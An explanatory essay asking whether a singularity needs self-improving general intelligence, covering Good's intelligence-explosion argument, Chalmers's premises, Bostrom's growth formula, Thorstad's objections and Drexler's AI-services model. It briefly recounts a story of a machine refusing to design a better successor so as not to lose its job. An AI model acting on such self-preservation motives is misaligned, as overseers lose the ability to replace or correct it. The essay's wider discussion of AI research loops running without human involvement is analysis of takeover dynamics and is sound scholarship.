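# Does the Singularity Require Self-Improving General Intelligence? Self-Improving AI and Self-Replicating Machines Compared

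## What "singularity", "self-improvement" and "self-replication" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change accelerates beyond human ability to follow or predict it. Many accounts of how it could begin rest on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965: a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier worked on machines that build copies of themselves. Self-improvement produces better machines, whereas self-replication produces more of them, but the two are easily confused because both involve machines making machines and both could in theory produce fast growth. The word "singularity" has also changed meaning several times since 1958.

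### Where the word came from

This use of "singularity" comes from Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of a friend, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that the trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He gave the idea one sentence, which does not mention thinking machines. He did not say which of the two men used the word, though later writers have credited it to von Neumann.

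Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the singularity to machine intelligence. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared what would follow to the centre of a black hole because nobody could see into it. This bothered him partly as a writer, because a novelist cannot extrapolate to an interstellar future if the world stops being intelligible within a century. In a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes, Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both men thought the future would become unknowable, but Vinge thought this would happen because technology "creates something that is smarter than human".

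In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called superhumanity the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would only get a glut of technical riches. He listed four ways to reach it: a computer that "wakes up", a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is an AI project in the usual sense.

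The inventor Ray Kurzweil moved the emphasis back to acceleration. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected it to end with people merging with their technology, and he stated that growth rates would stay finite. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he repeats that "singularity" is a metaphor and keeps his predicted date of about 2045.

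### Senses and schools

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three senses of the term: a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences; a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity; and a core sense, which is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Chalmers uses the core sense. He also separates an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster processors make for faster designers, who produce the next processors sooner. Neither implies the other. Vinge illustrated the difference between speed and intelligence with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might not reach one human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

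In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted advocates of the singularity into schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

- Accelerating change (Kurzweil). Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the coming pace. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let a forecaster put dates on inventions.
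- Event horizon (Vinge). Minds smarter than human ones would make a future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody less intelligent can predict anything about it.
- Intelligence explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). Smarter minds can work on making minds smarter, which closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a critical mass, until physical limits intervene.

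The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones contradict each other. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. The event-horizon school says that period can't be predicted, and the forecaster is also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take over the work.

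### Steady doubling and shrinking doubling times

Some of this disagreement is about the shape of the growth curve. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, and super-exponential if it keeps shrinking. Chalmers quotes an example that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later disowned. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are programs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The table compares this case with steady doubling and with an intermediate case in which doubling times shrink more slowly.

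| Doublings so far | Size (start = 1) | Years elapsed if each doubling takes 2 years | Years elapsed if doublings take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 … years | Years elapsed if doublings take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 … years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.67 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4.17 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 5.86 | 3.996 |

The last column never reaches four years, however many rows are added. The quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. This is singular growth, the strict mathematical meaning of "singularity". The gentler case looks similar at first but has no such date. A thousand doublings take about 15 years and a million take about 29. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that modellers have neglected this intermediate class, partly because the standard equations skip it. Kurzweil's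 "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth grows exponentially, also belongs to this class.

Few people, if any, expect a real quantity to go to infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that people now use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, including those whose equations contain no singularity.

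### Three readings of "general intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025) the standard is the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and the test adapts the batteries that psychologists give to people, with a score from 0% to 100%. OpenAI's wording, one of many that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects, concerns jobs: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. These are not the same bar. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the psychometric kind of definition leaves autonomous agency out, so a system could in principle do very well on the tests and still be unable to run a project by itself. (On those tests the systems of 2024 and 2025 came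 out "jagged", strong on knowledge and weak on storing long-term memories.)

A narrower reading requires only competence at every task in AI research, from having ideas and writing code to running experiments and judging the results. Such a system could be incompetent in other fields, such as contract law. It is debatable whether it would count as narrow, since AI research itself involves many kinds of tasks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets no required level of intelligence. In its account, improvement begins to amplify itself when a gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress.

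The remaining reading is about learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it has had. With unlimited practice, a system could become skilled at any number of tasks and have hardly any intelligence in this sense. So a program trained heavily on today's AI research might do all of it well, which would satisfy the research reading, but fail the learning reading because it stalled when the research moved on to unfamiliar problems.

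### Changing, improving, and getting better at improving

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three ways a program can change itself. Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better at anything. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code to evade detection software. Self-improvement makes a program better at its task, typically by tuning. A genetic algorithm, for instance, breeds candidate settings and keeps those that score best. The easy gains come early and then run out, and the underlying method usually stays the same. Recursive self-improvement makes a program better at improving itself. Each version is better than the last at producing the next, and may replace the original method entirely, more than once.

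Running a program on its own code isn't enough to count as self-improvement. Yampolskiy's example is a program that speeds up other programs. The first time it runs on itself, it becomes perhaps 20% faster. A second pass gives 3%, and after a few more passes the gains are zero. Buying hardware doesn't qualify either. A system with more memory of the same type performs better but is no better at improving itself, though it might be if it engineered a faster type of memory.

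Later authors use the terms more loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists several things called "self-improvement": systems that revise their own answers, models that train on their own output, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes them by whether the change outlasts the episode and whether it alters the procedure that makes later changes, neither of which is true of a revised answer.

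Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" even where people still do almost all the work and the gains soon taper off. Yampolskiy's version is supposed to escape diminishing returns, and in 2015 he knew of no working example. People using these two definitions could therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement was happening there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a definition somewhere between the two. The loop may include AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, and no single program has to rewrite itself, but the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement. Evidence that AI is doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that this requirement is met.

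### Copying

A replicator is a machine, program or organism that makes copies of itself. Kurzweil describes one in *The Six Epochs*, in a parable about technological progress. Lily pads on a lake double in number every few days. At first they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they cover all of it. The last pad has the same design as the first and took as long to grow. With a fixed design and a fixed generation time (the time one trip round the loop takes), copying gives steady doubling at best, as in the third column of the table. The doubling time shrinks only if some part of the process improves.

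A system can copy itself without improving, improve without multiplying, or do both. A computer virus that disguises its code modifies itself as it copies itself, but does not improve. An AI system that designed one better successor and then shut down would improve without multiplying. Living things copy themselves with errors, and natural selection keeps the useful errors, so they slowly improve as they multiply. Von Neumann also considered this combination. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he held that an automaton above some critical level of complexity could produce others more complex than itself.

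Self-improvement and self-replication are harder to separate in software. Ord points out that the amount of AI labour equals the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so improving the program also increases the workforce. The extra copies can then do research and find further improvements. Ord calls this a labour explosion, and he warns that a model of it is not yet a model of an intelligence explosion, because nothing in it has become smarter. Hardware growth can also involve both improvement and replication. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. A better chip design is an improvement, but a new factory making an existing design only adds to the number of chips.

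### What "require" could mean

Whether a singularity requires self-improving general intelligence can depend on how "singularity" is defined. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. Chalmers's core sense of the term also includes Good's loop. Definitions like these require some form of self-improvement, so no evidence could show that a singularity is possible without it. Vinge's definition requires superhuman minds but not a loop, or even a machine, since his list of ways such minds could arise includes biology. Ulam's sentence doesn't specify a mechanism.

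In the loose sense, the question becomes causal. Answering yes means claiming that technological change could not outrun human understanding unless a self-improving general intelligence drove it. One credible counterexample, even an improbable one, would refute that claim. Good's argument does not establish it, because he argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be enough to set off an explosion, not that nothing else could. Self-improvement and general intelligence are also separate conditions. For example, a research loop made up of people and narrow AI systems could improve itself without a generally intelligent machine.

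A forecaster may care less about whether a singularity requires recursive self-improvement than about whether self-improvement is the most likely route to one. Judging that takes evidence on how fast self-improvement could proceed, what would slow it down and how other routes compare. Someone can consider it by far the most likely route but deny that it is necessary, or believe that a singularity would require it but expect neither to happen.

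## The argument that self-improvement causes an intelligence explosion

Good's 1965 argument is still the main reason for thinking that a self-improving machine would be enough to cause a singularity. Chalmers reformulated it in 2010 with fewer assumptions, and in one of his versions the machine needs less general intelligence than Good's wording suggests. The most disputed premise is that a better designer can always make a proportionately better successor.

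### Good's premises

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument takes only a few lines. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs like this:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine does it better than any person.
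3. People designed this machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to each new machine, so machine intelligence keeps rising and leaves people far behind.

Good supported the first premise with a guess about cost. He wrote that a machine of ordinary human ability would be a waste of money, but that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent machine by spending twice as much. He also considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

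General intelligence enters the argument only through the definition. The word "all" guarantees that the machine is good at designing machines, and the later steps use no other skill. The argument would work just as well for a machine that far surpassed everyone at designing machines but could not write a poem. Good had given a version without the word "all" a few years earlier, in a lecture for IBM titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). There he asked only for a machine "good enough" to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million.

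He did expect the machine to be broadly capable. It would have to handle ordinary language so that an instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also thought that natural language, or something like it, might be essential to scientific imagination. Breadth is therefore a prediction about what a good designer would be like, and the rest of the argument could hold even if that prediction were wrong.

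Good (1962) described a possible route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Several such machines might communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case he hoped specially bred men and women would bring about explosive progress instead.

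None of these versions specifies how much better each new machine would be. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recalls a parody that shows why this matters. A teacher at a discussion in Berkeley applied Good's reasoning to teaching. A superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better than another does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the gains may shrink because the human brain has limited capacity. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing machines is different.

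### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers splits the argument into labeled stages. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

- The equivalence premise: there will be AI before long.
- The extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
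- The amplification premise: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to continue or prevent others from continuing.

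He supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He later gave this argument less weight because, even if intelligent life were very unlikely to evolve, people would still find themselves on a planet where it had.

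Whether the extension premise is true depends on how people make the first AI. Some methods produce intelligence but offer no obvious way to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one, and brain emulation is another, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, since researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

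The amplification premise makes Good's argument precise by assuming that each system creates a successor whose intelligence is higher by at least some fixed ratio. If the ratio is 1.1, a gain of 10% per generation, intelligence multiplies a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers derives the premise from his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He accepts that the thesis might fail. If the gains halved each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement would never reach 22%.

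The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series, because every successor must improve on its creator by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether successors that good will keep appearing. Chalmers has no proof that they will, and he thinks his whole case may depend largely on this question.

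### A capacity that amplifies itself

Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared between people, let alone between people and machines. Chalmers therefore gives a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It uses one capacity, G, that feeds back on itself, and another, H, that people care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some particular reasoning ability.

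Write G(x) for the amount of G that a system x has, and G′(x) for the highest G of any system that x is able to create. G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if two conditions hold:

- People can create a system that has more G than they do. In symbols, G′(people) > G(people).
- Among the systems that descend from people with ever higher G, an advantage in G brings at least a proportionate advantage in G′. If system a has more G than system b, then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

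Suppose people build a system with 1.1 times their own G. By the second condition, the best system it can build has at least 1.1 times the G of the best that people can build. It can therefore build a successor with at least 1.1 times its own G. The same reasoning applies to every later system, so without defeaters G rises past any level.

The connection between G and H can be much looser. For every level of H, some level of G must be high enough to guarantee it. A huge rise in G might produce only a small rise in H, but H would still rise without limit. Chalmers also weakens the conditions in several ways. They need to hold only within one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond human level. Two capacities can amplify each other even if neither amplifies itself. G may also be connected to the ability to create systems that have H, instead of to H directly.

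Skill at chess meets the first condition, because people have built programs that play better than they do. It fails the second, because a stronger chess program is no better at making chess programs. Programs that learn by playing against themselves come closer to meeting it, since a stronger player gives itself harder practice. But the training procedure turns those games into a better player, and getting better at chess does not improve the procedure. Skill at chess can still be an H, because a system that kept getting better at designing programs could design better and better chess players until they played perfectly.

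Skill at AI research is a better candidate for G because AI researchers build AI systems, which may include systems that do AI research. The first condition then requires people to build a system that is better at AI research than they are. Chalmers thinks there is at least a reasonable case that they can do this for programming, but research also involves choosing problems and judging results. The second condition is the proportionality thesis restricted to research ability.

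Chalmers does not give enough detail to test that condition. Comparing designers requires a fixed budget of time and equipment, because a mediocre team with a century to work might build what an excellent team builds in a year. It also requires a sensible scale. Chalmers warns that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Calling one AI researcher twice as good as another therefore needs a meaning independent of the argument, such as getting the same results in half the time.

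The connection to H is easier to satisfy. A system that did excellent AI research but knew no medicine might still be able to build a system that was good at medicine. The loop could then produce general intelligence without needing it at the start.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter, one of Chalmers's commentators, also separated a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and he asked what each would look like to the people inside it. If everything in a simulated society, including its inhabitants, ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would have nothing slower to compare themselves with. They would do a thousand years of work in one year of outside time, but they would be no better at it. Chalmers agrees that they might not notice the speedup, though he expects that some processes would stay slow enough to reveal it.

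In practice, gains in speed and gains in intelligence are hard to separate. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. To do even one scientist's five years of thinking in a second, it would have to think about 158 million times faster. He puts such a being at least as far above people as people are above dogs. So he thinks that even if intelligence stopped improving, growth in speed and numbers could produce something close to AI++. But the example overstates what speed alone could do, because much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building plants and separating uranium, which faster thinking could not have compressed into a second.

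### Why Yudkowsky and Bostrom emphasise recursion

Yudkowsky thinks that recursion makes an intelligence explosion different in kind from ordinary technical progress. His 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement* considers what happens when a process that is good at improving other processes is applied to itself. He expected it either to "flatline" or to "FOOM", his word for a very rapid take-off, and thought that progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. He compared this to nuclear fission, where a reaction stays steady only in a narrow range between dying out and running away. But this reasoning leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. If each round took ten years, even a loop with strong feedback could look like ordinary progress for a long while.

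In another post from that debate, *Recursion Magic*, he distinguished between useful tools and tools that help make better tools. Computers make office work more productive, but that work does not improve computers. Programmers do use programming languages to write new programming languages, which is a real loop, but he doubted that it had sped up computer science by much. People's discoveries also help them make further discoveries, but the human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking would be changing the system that makes the discoveries.

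Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned this into a research question about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve its algorithms or get more computing power. He wanted each side in the debate to draw its expected returns as a curve that could be tested against historical evidence. For example, he read the growth of the brain in human ancestors as a sign that additional brain tissue became more worthwhile over time, presumably because evolution was also improving how brains were wired. That would count against steeply diminishing returns, but natural selection provides only indirect evidence about what engineers could achieve.

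The philosopher Nick Bostrom put recursion into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets it out as follows:

Rate of intelligence change = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. While people do all the design work, the effort does not depend on how intelligent the system is. Once the system does the design work itself, every gain in its intelligence adds to the effort. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the growth rate is proportional to intelligence squared, and intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. In Bostrom's numerical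 example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months, and would become infinite at 18.

Both writers have generally intelligent systems in mind. According to the foreword to the collected debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who was the sceptic, the main subject was whether "generally intelligent AIs" could quickly improve themselves. Bostrom suggested that an AI might reach a point where its general reasoning contributes more to its performance than its specialised skills do, and that it could then apply this reasoning to its own design. Redesigning a mind also involves many kinds of work, and people would have to do whatever the system couldn't, at human speed. This is a reason to expect that the system would need a wide range of research skills, but it doesn't show that the system would need to match people at everything else.

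### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may reach human-level intelligence. He doubts that a long period of accelerating growth would then leave them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this is an extraordinary prediction and that its supporters have not produced the evidence it needs, though he does not claim that it is impossible. Growth that looks unstoppable often levels off. A model published in 1960 projected an infinite human population by 2026, but the United Nations forecasts that Thorstad cites show the population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

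How extraordinary the prediction is depends on how fast the growth is supposed to be. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. With a doubling every two years, it takes 20, which is fast enough for Chalmers's version, which allows decades. Transistor counts have grown at about that pace for half a century, so there is a precedent, at least in hardware. Thorstad's demand for stronger evidence has much more force against a take-off within minutes, hours or days, which Bostrom thought was a serious possibility.

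Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by adding people and money, as each researcher's contribution fell 18-fold. Thorstad accepts that AI researchers might be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, but he replies that the shortage of easy discoveries is a feature of the problem, so it would slow any researcher down.

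A defender of the argument can accept this evidence. Moore's law continued because research effort grew fast enough to offset falling productivity, and in a self-improving loop each gain would add to that effort. Whether an explosion follows depends on whether effort grows faster than productivity falls. That depends on the returns to AI research, which can't be determined from data on drug and crop research.

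The same history bears on Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls. He supposed that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that each doubling took no more effort than the last although it added twice as much. Thorstad objects that effort rose 18-fold. If the number of transistors were a fair measure of intelligence, Bostrom's formula would still give singular growth after this correction, provided that effort keeps pace with intelligence. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number by about three million, so although the effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, the effort needed for each additional transistor fell more than 160,000-fold. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense is effort per unit, so it would have fallen only slightly more slowly than he assumed.

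Thorstad's stronger point is that transistor counts are not a fair measure of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly. If intelligence has risen by equal amounts each year while effort has multiplied, then recalcitrance has increased, and Bostrom's model no longer gives even exponential growth.

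The chess and Go results, however, depend on the scale used. In the Elo rating system, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers raised this problem with measures, and it affects both sides of the argument. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a system has become at improving AI. The evidence also mostly concerns adding hardware, whereas the loop Yudkowsky describes includes finding better algorithms.

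Bottlenecks could also limit an intelligence explosion. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Mining materials and building factories may be slow steps like this. Chalmers's remarks on new methods suggest a partial reply. More intelligent systems would keep finding different ways to do the work, and the tenfold limit applies only while the slow step is part of it. That is plausible for slow software but less so for a factory. Thorstad sometimes writes that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion, but his example shows only that it would cap the speed-up, and AI research at ten times its present pace would still be a very large change.

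He also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near them. He argues that it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently come close to the maximum. He also expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Even if he is right about how much room there is above human intelligence, it doesn't follow that machines could cross it quickly.

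The remaining objection is that Chalmers offers very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He relies mainly on one example, in which a modest difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single point from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the difference was modest. And many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed what he designed. Although this does not show that the thesis is false, it is a serious weakness in Chalmers's case, because a thesis about dozens of successive generations needs evidence from more than one.

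### Which ability has to feed back, and how far it must reach

If Chalmers's premises hold, the feedback loop depends on each system being able to create another that is better at creating such systems. General intelligence would be enough only if it reliably came with this ability, and Thorstad's point about Turing's contemporaries is a reason to doubt that it does. Chalmers notes that the loop could start with a system well below the human level if that system could design a significantly better one, but he finds it unclear whether any such system exists.

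For the self-improvement loop to run without waiting for people, machines must be able to do every step that would otherwise hold it up, from finding an idea and building the successor to checking that the successor is better. Early improvements might need only better code, but later ones might need new kinds of chip, and machines would then also have to design chips and run factories. These abilities go far beyond programming but still leave out much of what an educated adult can do. One machine would not need all of them, because Chalmers allows capacities to amplify one another jointly. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed dividing such work among many specialised AI services.

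For the ability to increase a hundredfold, the proportionality thesis has to hold for only 49 generations if each improves on the last by 10%, or seven if each is twice as good as the last. The ability does not have to keep growing after that.

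## Arguments that a singularity could come without a self-improving general intelligence

In Good's argument, a single generally intelligent machine designs its own successor. Other writers have proposed routes to a singularity that omit some part of this, relying instead on people with better tools or better brains, many specialised programs working together, or larger numbers of inventors. These routes often still depend on general intelligence, most often that of the people who keep the process going.

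### Networks, interfaces and better brains

Three of the four routes to the singularity that Vinge listed in 1993 do not need a stand-alone AI. He called the ones that use networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and he thought they were very likely much easier than building a superhuman AI, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He thought the internet was advancing fastest of the projects he discussed and might bring about the singularity first.

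He also suggested software that would make a team more effective than its members, as well as direct connections to the brain. He estimated that a link through the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. Adding the link without sacrificing eyesight would be much harder, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop around the device.

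He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. Garry Kasparov played in one such event in 1998, and for some years the teams were stronger than programs playing alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. In some fields, amplification may therefore last only until the machine no longer benefits from the person.

These routes rely on the general intelligence people already have instead of an artificial mind. They are good counterexamples to the claim that a singularity requires AGI, but they don't show that narrow abilities would be enough.

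Enhancing human intelligence would also involve self-improvement. Vinge saw no reason why superhuman minds would not create still more intelligent ones, at ever shorter intervals. Such short intervals seem unlikely with biological enhancement. If scientists have to enhance a brain before birth, each generation needs at least 20 years to grow up and train, so ten generations need at least two centuries. Engineers could replace a brain-computer interface every few years, but the brain connected to it would stay the same. Enhanced scientists might build AI, however, in which case biological enhancement would only have started the process.

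### Many services and no self-improving agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI could speed up its own development without any single machine that improves itself. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips. None of these tasks requires competence at everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, one after another, and each success can speed up work on the rest. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services", where a service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program.

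By 2017 researchers already had programs that searched for better neural-network designs and better training rules. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected this and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. One cycle of a more automated version might go like this:

1. A search program tries thousands of variations on a training method, using small test models, and keeps the ones that learn fastest. People have chosen which kinds of variation it tries.
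2. A testing program uses the surviving methods to train larger models and rejects any method that stops working at that scale.
3. The research team puts the best method into a shared library of components.
4. A builder program combines components from the library with data and a measure of success for a particular task. It makes a translation system for a customer and a new search program for the research team.
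5. The team retires the old search program. The new one needs fewer trials to find a good method, so the next cycle is cheaper.

The improvement is recursive because the cycle produced a better tool for running the next cycle. This is true even though no program has changed its own code or has the job of improving itself, and the translation system can't develop AI.

The time people need for their part of the work can limit how fast this goes. Suppose a cycle takes ten weeks, with four weeks of human work on choosing problems and reviewing results, and six weeks of work by programs. If each cycle halves the programs' time, the next takes seven weeks and the one after that five and a half, but no cycle takes less than four. Drexler answers that people can move out of the inner loop. Basic research produces algorithms and other components that need not affect the outside world directly, so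 he thinks it needs little human intervention, and people can monitor it without slowing it down. He sees "no obvious limit" to the resulting pace, but that is too strong, since faster cycles don't guarantee that there will always be another good algorithm to find.

One objection is that a collection of services able to do everything is itself a general intelligence. Drexler agrees. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop that same month, Drexler (2019) wrote that the "C" in the name fills the same role as the "G" in AGI. He counts the ability to keep developing new abilities as general intelligence, and he places it in the whole system instead of in any one program. He denies that this system has to be an agent, meaning something that pursues goals of its own in the world.

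So this account still involves general intelligence, but it matters when the system needs it. If a limited set of services is enough for AI research, general ability could be a product of the loop, as with Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity. But if research changes so that every few cycles it calls for a kind of work no existing service can do, something has to develop the new service. Drexler himself calls that open-ended ability general intelligence. Unless people supplied it, the system would need it almost from the start.

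Another objection is that a unified agent would outcompete the services. It could remember why earlier experiments failed, use what it learned on one task in another, and avoid the delays of passing work between programs. Drexler replies that putting a boundary around a complicated system doesn't make its contents simpler. An agent that develops AI would need all the same abilities, plus tight integration and autonomy, which make it harder to build. Separate components are also easier to test, and developers can compare rival versions or have one system look for faults in another. He also argues that a program would have to be good at developing AI before it could improve itself enough to become dangerous, so its owners could use it for ordinary AI research first.

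The claim about difficulty looks weaker now than it did in January 2019. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month later, and later models could translate, program and answer medical questions with a single network. Training one broad model and adapting it can be easier than building a separate system for each task. Drexler's argument about order holds up better, because it also applies to broad models. A company with a model that is good at AI research can assign copies of it to separate research tasks without having any copy redesign itself.

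Drexler claims that an intelligence explosion could begin without unified agents. This is plausible, provided that the services cover enough of the research. He also says that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that advanced services would make agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build unified agents unless others actively prevent it.

### Automating science by any means

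In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Holden Karnofsky describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. This is any AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky defines PASTA by its results, so it need not think like a person, and he says that something narrower than AGI would be enough.

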